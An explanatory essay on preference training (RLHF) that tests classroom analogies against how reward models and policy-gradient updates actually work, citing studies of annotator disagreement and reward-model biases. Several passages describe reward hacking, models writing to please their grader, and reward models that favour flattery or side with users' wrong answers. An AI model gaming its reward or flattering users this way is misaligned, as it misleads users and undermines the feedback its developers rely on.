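# What classroom analogies for preference training leave out

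## What is preference training, and how does the classroom analogy describe it?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two or more answers is better. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Engineers train a second network to predict their choices, then train the language model to write answers that the second network scores highly. RLHF became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it remains one of the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot.

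Explanations for beginners often compare this procedure to a classroom. People are the teacher, the second network is a teaching assistant who has learned the teacher's taste, and the language model is a student working for better grades. Readers first need a plain account of the procedure to tell which parts of the analogy fit closely and which do not fit at all.

### One prompt, from start to finish

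Suppose someone asks a language model to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. This example comes from *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several open language models.

Before preference training, the model goes through pretraining. Engineers run it over trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, books and code, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token. A pretrained model does not consistently answer questions. Given the line about the sky, it may explain or it may continue with another exam question, since web pages do both. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model. It continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with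 George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, gambling law, plant breeders' rights and finally a remark about the Gregorian calendar.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a good sentence about the blue sky, and engineers train the model to reproduce it, token by token, when given that request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of this stage and the later ones. The team at OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 prompts with example answers. At first the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the older GPT-3 model. The team named the finished models InstructGPT.

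After fine-tuning, the model answers questions, but not always well, so preference training comes next. The model writes two answers to the sky request, which differ because it samples from its probabilities. In Lambert's pair, one answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other trails off into "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator, a person who compares or rates model answers, picks the first. In the basic method, only that choice passes to the next stage, without a reason or a score.

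Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a technical introduction from a company that hosts open models, gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores: people's direct scores are noisy and follow no common scale, so comparisons make a cleaner dataset. Lambert gives a more basic reason. Most people can say which of two poems is better, but few can write a masterpiece, and nobody has a formula for "helpful". To get more comparisons from each annotator's time, Ouyang and colleagues showed four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. They used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

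Engineers use the comparisons to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust it until the answers that annotators preferred tend to get the higher number. To use invented but plausible figures, it might give the Rayleigh answer 1.8 and the vague one −0.4. Ouyang and colleagues made their reward model by taking a fine-tuned language model, removing its last layer and training it to output a score. It had 6 billion parameters, while the largest model it scored had 175 billion. In classroom terms, the assistant who does the marking is a converted student, much smaller than the student whose work it marks. DeepMind, according to Hugging Face, instead used 70-billion-parameter models both as the reward model and as the model being scored.

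In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, receives the sky request again and writes a new answer that no annotator has seen. The reward model scores the answer, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The episode then ends, and the policy receives the next prompt. OpenAI's team used about 31,000 customer prompts at this stage, none of which had human labels. The team also penalised the policy for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. Hugging Face warns that without such a penalty, the policy can produce gibberish that happens to earn a high score.

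Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some of that gain must come from the example answers, so a better measure of the preference stages is a comparison with a model whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Annotators preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of those comparisons. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the preference wasn't limited to the people whose taste had shaped the model.

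A team can repeat the stages by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, fitting a new reward model and training again. OpenAI did a little of this, though most of its comparisons came from the supervised model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) describes a faster loop at Anthropic, which updated its models every week with new human feedback.

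### Where the procedure stands in 2026

Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe unchanged. By Lambert's rough chronology, the field spent 2023 reproducing the basics, and in 2024 the developers of many open models switched to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO is still preference training, but it needs no separate reward model, so analogies that use a teaching assistant to represent the reward model fit it poorly.

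Language models have also taken over much of the comparing from people. RLHF took its name from human feedback, Lambert remarks, "but today much of it is AI feedback", in which another language model picks between the two sentences about the sky. People are still involved. In November 2026, WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026) reported that people working with OpenAI review ChatGPT conversations to improve the system. Two months earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) described agencies that manage upwards of 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts. Several contractors had reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools in work meant to train OpenAI's models, so some judgements attributed to people may have come from AI.

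The larger change is the growth of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding task, it runs tests. This method needs no annotators or reward model. Lambert calls such a reward exact, in contrast to the learned stand-in used in RLHF. That seems right for arithmetic but less so for software, since a bad program can still pass a given set of tests.

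Preferences are still useful, though, because a one-sentence explanation of the sky can be accurate but stilted or pitched at the wrong reader, and a test suite wouldn't catch either problem. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference examples by Lambert's count, compared with roughly 100,000 for InstructGPT. Lambert says human preferences "haven't gone away" but are evolving more slowly, outside the industry's main focus.

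### The same procedure as a classroom

The fullest version of the classroom analogy is in smarttldr's *Reward Modeling*, a page in the "Explain Like I'm 5" style that is a good example of popular explanation, though not an authority on the technique. The reader imagines teaching a student through writing assignments and explaining each time why one essay was better than another. After thousands of these comparisons, a teaching assistant can predict the teacher's grades, so the teacher no longer has to read every essay. The assistant represents the reward model. According to the page, humans compare perhaps 50,000 pairs of answers while the reward model scores millions, which shows clearly why an assistant is useful.

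The page also warns that the AI can learn to "game" the reward model with answers that only look helpful, or that are long because length sometimes goes with higher scores. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. The criticism that the classroom analogy hides reward hacking therefore does not apply to this example.

Other writers assign the roles differently. The newsletter AI Enterprise Vision describes a "language student" who already knows the basics, with the collection of feedback as homework and the reward model as a "grading system". *What is a reward model in AI?* (2026), a glossary entry from the small news site Naru News, lists as a common misunderstanding the idea that the reward model is like a teacher who knows the right answers. It calls this idea "only partly right" because the reward model does score answers, but it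 has learned which ones people picked, and people can pick a wrong one. Since the reward model is an assistant in one explainer and a teacher in another, someone who reads both may well be unsure whose judgement the model is learning.

An older version of the analogy has no teaching assistant. Liu (2023), in *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an essay for a prize at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that people should give a machine good sense organs and then teach it. In the essay's account of RLHF, the learner gets both a reward signal and feedback from a "human teacher". That describes some earlier systems fairly well, such as COACH (2017), in which a person's approval and disapproval went directly into the learning rule. It does not describe InstructGPT, where the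 policy's reward came from the reward model and the annotators' choices reached the policy only through that model. The teaching-assistant version is more accurate on this point.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares training large language models (LLMs) to schooling in a social-media post that the blog Limboy reproduces. The post begins, "We have to take the LLMs to school", and matches three kinds of material found in any textbook to stages of training. Exposition gives background knowledge, as pretraining does. Worked problems show how an expert reaches a solution, and they correspond to supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers that people have written. Practice problems, which Karpathy equates with reinforcement learning, give the student a question and the final answer but not the steps between, so the student has to try things until something works.

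Karpathy's analogy is hard to improve on as an account of training on checkable answers, but it leaves out preference training, so it shouldn't be mistaken for an account of RLHF, which is easy to do. His practice problems always come with a final answer. The request about the sky has only better and worse sentences, and a textbook's answer key doesn't list which of two essays a panel of readers would prefer. The analogy also has no annotators and nothing that resembles a reward model.

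The table below matches the parts, taking the teaching-assistant story as the main version and adding Karpathy's textbook where it applies.

| In the classroom | In training | What it does there |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Policy (the language model in training) | Produces answers |
| Essay topic | Prompt | Asks for an answer |
| Essay | Sampled answer | Receives a comparison or a score |
| Teacher | Annotators, or an AI model in their place | Choose the better answer |
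| Teaching assistant | Reward model | Gives any answer a number |
| Grade | Reward | Determines how the weights change |
| Exposition in a textbook | Pretraining text | Supplies general knowledge |
| Worked problems | Example answers in supervised fine-tuning | Supply text to imitate |
| Practice problems with final answers | Tasks that a program can check | Give a reward without annotators |
| No counterpart | Optimisation algorithm | Changes the weights |
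| No counterpart | Reference model | Anchors the policy to its starting point |

Two parts of preference training have no counterpart in the classroom. Students do their own learning, so a school needs no separate party to alter their brains after each essay. A school also does not keep a frozen copy of the student from the start of term to check that this month's essays have not strayed too far from what the copy would have written.

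Technical writing mostly avoids the classroom analogy, although it still uses verbs associated with teaching. Hugging Face explains the training stages without mentioning a teacher. Lambert writes that fine-tuning "teaches" a model to answer in a certain format, but uses racing cars as an analogy.

The analogy's vocabulary also clashes with that of machine learning, where "teacher" and "student" are the established names for the two models in distillation, so "student model" in a research paper probably refers to that. Distillation differs from preference training in that engineers train one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce another's output. If the teacher, partway through a sentence about the sky, gives "scattering" a probability of 70% and "refraction" 20%, training pushes the student's probabilities towards those numbers. This guidance is far more detailed than a single score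 for a whole answer. The student learns entirely by imitation, whereas an annotator in RLHF may be unable to write the answer they prefer. A model can go through both procedures. Hugging Face notes that Anthropic made its starting model for RLHF by distilling an earlier one.

### A test for the analogy

In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a way to sort an analogy into parts, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Her method is more useful than observing that a language model is not really a pupil, since every analogy breaks down somewhere. *Models in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the stock example, which compares a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, and such shared properties make up the positive analogy. Colour belongs to the negative analogy, because balls have it and molecules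 don't. The neutral analogy contains possible similarities that nobody has settled yet, such as whether balls and molecules present the same cross-section when they collide.

The neutral part of an analogy is the most useful to researchers because it suggests things to check. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they ideally continue until they have sorted all of it into positive or negative. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but its neutral features turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron.

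Hesse also set analogies out in two columns, much like the table above, and distinguished the resemblance between items in a row from the connections among items in a column, which are often causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the layout with an argument from 1785, in which Thomas Reid reasoned that other planets might be inhabited because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The rows match, but the argument lacks a reason to think that those features make the earth habitable.

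The classroom table has the same problem. It reasonably pairs grade with reward and essay with answer. But in a school, a poor grade leads to a better next essay because a student reads the grade, cares about it, and decides to do something differently. In RLHF, an algorithm computes a change to the model's weights. Someone can accept every row of the table and still wrongly assume that the model has the student's reasons for improving as well as the student's role.

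Analogies also affect where people look for evidence. In the nineteenth century, some physicists likened atoms to tuning forks and searched the lines in the spectrum of light for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained those lines differently. That analogy was at least replaced by a better theory, but others become entrenched, and people begin to collect the data that fit them.

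In both the classroom story and RLHF, a cheap stand-in learns from a limited number of expensive human judgements and then does most of the marking. The analogy doesn't match RLHF when the teacher on the smarttldr page explains why one essay is better than another. An annotator may have excellent reasons for preferring the sentence about Rayleigh scattering, but the basic reward model receives only the choice, and the policy receives only a number.

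People disagree most about the neutral part of the analogy. Students know that somebody marks their work, and the shrewder ones write to please the marker. We can't tell from the table whether a language model ever comes to do something similar, choosing an answer because of what it has learned about its grader. Philosophers disagree about how much an analogy could support such a hypothesis. Hesse thought that the right kind of analogy could lend it some real support, while Paul Bartha holds that an analogy can only make it plausible enough to be worth testing. Researchers can run such tests on language models, so there is little reason to stop at plausibility.

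## Does the reward model learn the annotators' judgement?

By the end of the smarttldr story, the teaching assistant has "learned your judgment". Most reward models are trained more narrowly, to predict which of two answers an annotator will pick. How much of the annotators' judgement they learn this way depends on what the comparisons record, whether the annotators agree, and what the reward model had already learned before it saw any comparisons.

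### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score, r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large difference gives close to 0% or 100%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will pick A 73% of the time. The invented scores for the two sentences about the sky, 1.8 and −0.4, differ by 2.2, which corresponds to annotators picking the one about Rayleigh scattering 90% of the time.

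Training runs from choices back to scores. For each comparison, engineers compute a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the annotator actually made:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Engineers then adjust the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The strength of the push on the gap between the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator didn't make. That probability is 0.27 if the annotator picked A and 0.73 if the annotator picked B, so surprising choices change the model most.

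Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter. Scores of 2 and 1, 102 and 101, or −5 and −6 all predict the same 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first answer. The reward model therefore has no pass mark, whereas a school grade normally means something by itself. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, and the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. If a sentence about the sky and a poem both get a reward of 1.8, they need not be equally good.

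The chosen answer may not be good, either. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same textbook, that it is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison can be wrong. If both answers said the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, an annotator would still pick one.

### What a choice leaves out

Unlike the teacher in the smarttldr story, annotators usually pass on only which answer they preferred, even when they record more. In Anthropic's early work, annotators used an eight-point scale to show how strongly they preferred an answer and could add notes, but according to Lambert the team reduced the scale to a plain choice before training the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the information about strength by training the reward model to score two answers further apart when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped this for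 Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, so leaving out strength of preference may matter fairly little.

The missing reasons probably matter more, because annotators can make the same choice for many different reasons. Someone who picked the Rayleigh sentence may have valued its physics, its length or its confident tone, and the training data are the same in all three cases. More comparisons help only if they include sentences that have some of these features but not others, such as a long, confident sentence with incorrect physics.

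A single score also hides disagreement. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that an annotator picks A, which means a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The gap would be the same if every annotator mildly preferred A and picked it seven times out of ten, even though almost a third of people want a different answer in the first case and nobody minds much in the second. The gap gives the right probability for the next annotator's choice in both cases, but a developer can't tell from it whether to offer two versions of the answer.

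Teams that train only on the majority vote's winner discard even the 70% figure. A wins every recorded comparison, so widening the reward gap always lowers the loss. As a remedy, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes training an automatic judge to predict the whole spread of human judgements instead of one verdict.

### How far annotators agree

It is hard to say how much annotators agreed in early RLHF work. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most of the major papers gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

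Jafari and colleagues then measured agreement among three psychiatrists, who used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake would be most dangerous, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

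Three raters is a very small group, and they gave ratings, not comparisons. Some of their disagreement came from some raters being harsher than others, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Comparisons would remove that part, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still put two answers in the same order. But the raters would still sometimes pick different answers because their priorities differed. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and another gave more weight to culture.

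Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for disagreement of this kind in Malaysia. Their opening example is the date of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but some would point to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the judges.

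The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. So the figure mostly reflects how often people accept more than one answer when they don't have to choose, and the evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints has to come from the participants' written reasons. Chua and colleagues also compare their data with a procedure that keeps only one winner, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores.

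Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers by people in 75 countries. One annotator had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, one person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

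These inconsistencies did not average out, as random slips would over enough annotators. The less consistent annotators in the second dataset rated requests as about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as with the two sentences about the sky. They are more worried about questions of value, where an annotator may have no opinion until someone asks.

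In the classroom analogy, there is only one teacher's judgement to learn. In practice, the 70% in the earlier example could come from annotators who disagree with each other, from a mild preference they all share, or from annotators who would answer differently next week.

### How often the reward model picks the right answer

Researchers test reward models on answers whose quality they already know. The first widely used test, RewardBench, has become too easy, with the best models scoring above 95%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives this as one of its reasons for no longer using RewardBench to compare models.

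*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had actually asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and succeeds if that one gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original test. The best was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 84.1%, and it still ranked first when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined it for *One Bias After Another*.

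| Domain | What should score highest | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | The answer that keeps to the question | 98.4% |
| Safety | The answer that rightly complies or refuses | 96.7% |
| Factuality | The answer without false statements | 84.6% |
| Ties | Every correct answer, with little to separate them | 81.2% |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | The answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |

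The "ties" domain deals with the pass-mark problem in a small way. "Red" and "green" are both correct answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score both above "brown", by a margin larger than the difference between their own scores.

These are respectable results for a network that turns a whole answer into one number, but they don't show whether it has learned the annotators' judgement. Malik and colleagues tested for correctness instead of agreement with people's preferences, which they regard as too subjective for the purpose. A reward model that perfectly copied annotators who fall for confident mistakes would therefore score badly. To find out how closely reward models copy people's judgement, researchers need to have both judge the same pairs of answers.

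### What reward models over-credit

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran that comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had a language model rewrite answers so that the two in each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged every pair, and four reward models scored it.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs, which isn't much better than the 50% expected by chance. Ordinary pairs are easier, since real answers seldom differ only in padding, and a majority of three people is itself a noisy standard. But noise can't fully explain the disagreement, because it varied so much between features. The rate was only about 15% for lists, because people like them too, but above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

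The gap may arise from the training data. In a sample of those data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, a very slight preference. Jargon may accompany expertise in real answers, and the choice alone doesn't show which of the two the annotator liked. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. So, on the same pairs, the reward models favored features that people slightly disliked.

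With flattery, by contrast, the reward model has learned the annotators' judgement, and the problem is the judgement itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured flattering answers no more often than people did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier evidence that fits this, including a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people choose.

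Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they could tell when a superficial feature outweighed correctness. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong solution with a correct one that was either concise, at about 170 words, or padded to nearly 480. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually scored the correct solution higher when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

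The reward models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 22.6%, when the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with the same phrase, although the hedged version should score higher. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected the scores.

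Another test used only questions that a reward model got right when the user's message didn't suggest an answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The top model on RewardBench 2 did so in 31%.

Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length, doubt and order by subtracting a single direction from the network's internal activity, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because it also made the reward models less likely to accept correct suggestions. All these measurements come from reward models that were not yet being used to train a policy, and such training tends to magnify the errors.

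### Where the assistant comes from

Engineers usually make the reward model by converting a language model, as they did for InstructGPT. They often use a copy or close relative of the model they plan to train. The assistant is then little more than the student with a scoring layer added, and it starts with everything the student learned in pretraining.

Much of what a reward model inherits from its language model is useful. No set of preference comparisons could teach algebra from scratch, and a reward model can mark algebra only because the language model it was built on had already learned some. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher on mathematics than others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are generally strong at mathematics.

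Reward models get value biases as well as skills from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier observation. Researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

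The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 variations on the question. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mostly close the gap, so the 50,000 in the smarttldr story would not be enough. Even 100,000 did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

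These results show that two reward models trained on the same annotators' choices can end up with different values. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers who choose a base model are choosing values as well as performance, which seems fair, at least for teams with modest amounts of preference data. But one-word answers to a vague question are very unlike ordinary use, and the results don't mean that a Gemma-based reward model would misjudge a sentence about the sky.

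In RLHF, it helps if the reward model and the policy are built from the same starting model, though a school might worry about an assistant so closely related to the student. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models, one at a time, to train the same policy. Those built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they ranked near the top of the benchmark. The closeness may also have a drawback. Fein and colleagues found that a reward model's scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of one language model's style. The correlations averaged around 0.1 and reached 0.4 for particular language models. A policy could therefore earn some of its reward for writing in a familiar style.

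### Human assistants make mistakes too

A defender of the classroom analogy can reply that nobody expects a teaching assistant to grade exactly as the teacher would. Assistants fall for neat layout and a confident tone, favour essays that share their opinions, and sometimes give the same work different grades. They also have tastes that the teacher never taught them. The smarttldr page calls the reward model the most fragile part of RLHF. Someone who pictures a fallible assistant will correctly expect many of the reward model's mistakes, including those involving length, lists, confidence and flattery.

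The analogy is less helpful for explaining how such mistakes arise and how people correct them. An assistant who notices that the teacher keeps choosing essays full of jargon can ask whether the jargon was the reason. A reward model only receives more choices, so engineers have to discover the confusion themselves and add comparisons in which the answer with more jargon is not the better one. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by adding pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already favoured flattery less than people did and the extra pairs widened the gap.

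Unlike most schools, a reward model has no pass mark, and its single score doesn't show whether the annotators were divided or mildly agreed. A teaching assistant who knows that half the department would fail an essay can tell the teacher. Schools also tend to have several assistants with different quirks, so a student who benefits from one marker's weakness for jargon may have a different marker next term. In the basic form of RLHF, one reward model with one set of quirks scores every answer. Some researchers combine several reward models, which is closer to a department, but models built on the same language model may well share its biases.

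## How does a score change the model?

In RLHF, the optimisation algorithm uses the score to adjust the policy's weights slightly, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The score isn't normally part of the policy's input, so the policy can't study it as a student studies a marked essay.

### From scores to weights

The algorithms that made RLHF popular belong to a family called policy gradients. As Lambert explains, they multiply two things. One is a direction, meaning the change in the weights that would make a particular answer more likely. The other is a number for how good that answer was. A positive number moves the weights in that direction, and a negative number moves them the opposite way. Ronald Williams published the rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE:

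change in weights = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and ∇ log π is the direction that raises it fastest. The score is r, and α sets the size of the step. The baseline, b, is often the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Each sampled answer changes the model in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus the baseline. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing them on average. It also means that a reward model doesn't need a pass mark, since adding 100 to every score would raise the baseline by 100 too.

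Suppose the policy can give only three answers to the request about the sky. It gives the vague answer A half the time, the passable answer B 30% of the time and the good answer C 20% of the time. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4. The policy's average score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, which is the baseline.

| Answer | Probability | Score | Score minus baseline | Push | New probability |
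|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.45 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | +2.1 | +0.42 | 0.33 |

The pushes act on the logits, the raw numbers that a language model converts into probabilities. Averaged over many samples, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage. A gets a slightly larger push than C, although C is further from the baseline, because the policy writes A more often. A step of size 1 multiplies each probability by e raised to the power of its push, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The policy now gives the three answers about equally often, and its average score has risen from 1.9 to 2.3.

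A second step raises C to 0.52 and lowers B to 0.28. The first step pushed B up slightly, but the second pushes it down slightly because its score of 2 is now below the average. The closest classroom equivalent is grading on a curve, except that each attempt is compared with the student's own attempts rather than with classmates' work.

In real training, the policy could write far more answers than engineers could score, so they work from a small sample. The same weights produce every answer, so making C more likely also affects similar answers and answers to other prompts. This is how the policy improves on requests that weren't in its training. A full RLHF run also subtracts the penalty for drifting from the reference model from the score.

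None of these calculations includes a reason why C was better. If C had scored 4 for its tidy formatting rather than its physics, the pushes would be the same.

### Which words earned the score

An answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and training can only make it more likely by making its tokens more likely. Many current algorithms, including the popular Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), give every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose an answer explains Rayleigh scattering correctly, then wrongly adds that the sea also helps to colour the sky. If the whole answer scores above the baseline, the update makes both the explanation and the mistake more likely. Working out which parts of an answer deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem.

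Early RLHF partly solved this problem with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm associated with ChatGPT's release. PPO trains an additional network to estimate at each token how well the answer will score. If the estimate falls after the remark about the sea, the tokens in that remark get less credit. But this network must learn from the same final scores, and it uses a lot of memory. Later methods such as GRPO dropped it for simplicity.

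Karpathy, whose textbook analogy treats reinforcement learning as practice problems, criticised the method in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields one number at the end, and the algorithm applies that number to every step.

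Karpathy said that a person would never make hundreds of attempts, and after finding a solution would review which parts had gone well and which hadn't. He knew of nothing equivalent in language models at the time, though papers attempting it were starting to appear. He still considered reinforcement learning better than the imitation that preceded it, because a model can discover solutions that no person has written down.

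The complaint about wrong turns describes a single attempt better than a whole training run. A useless detour also appears in failed attempts, which make it less likely again. Over enough samples, training mainly reinforces the features that go with higher scores. But this averaging takes a great many attempts, and it doesn't help when the mistake usually accompanies the good part. If most answers that explain scattering well also mention the sea, the scores can't be used to separate the two.

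### How much a score can carry

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of efficient fine-tuning from Thinking Machines, estimated how little information passes through Karpathy's straw. In the REINFORCE formula, the direction depends only on the policy and the answer it wrote. What the grader rewards affects the update only through the advantage. If the grader marks answers right or wrong, each answer provides at most about one bit of information about what the grader rewards. A reward model's scores are finer, but even 16 distinguishable levels would provide at most four bits per answer, regardless of its length.

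Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, provides some information with every token of an example answer. Thinking Machines estimated that it provides roughly a thousand times as much information per token as scores do when answers are thousands of tokens long. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, the scores came to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. These bit counts are upper limits, and they may apply only to policy gradients. A model that fails every attempt gets no information from its scores, because they all equal the baseline.

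It is puzzling that such training works when a single attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as the blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. It may work partly because the model needs to learn very little. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a Qwen model with over 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers (26 bytes in total), each of which adjusted many weights at once through fixed random patterns. Reinforcement learning on these numbers raised accuracy on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on the same numbers reached only 83%.

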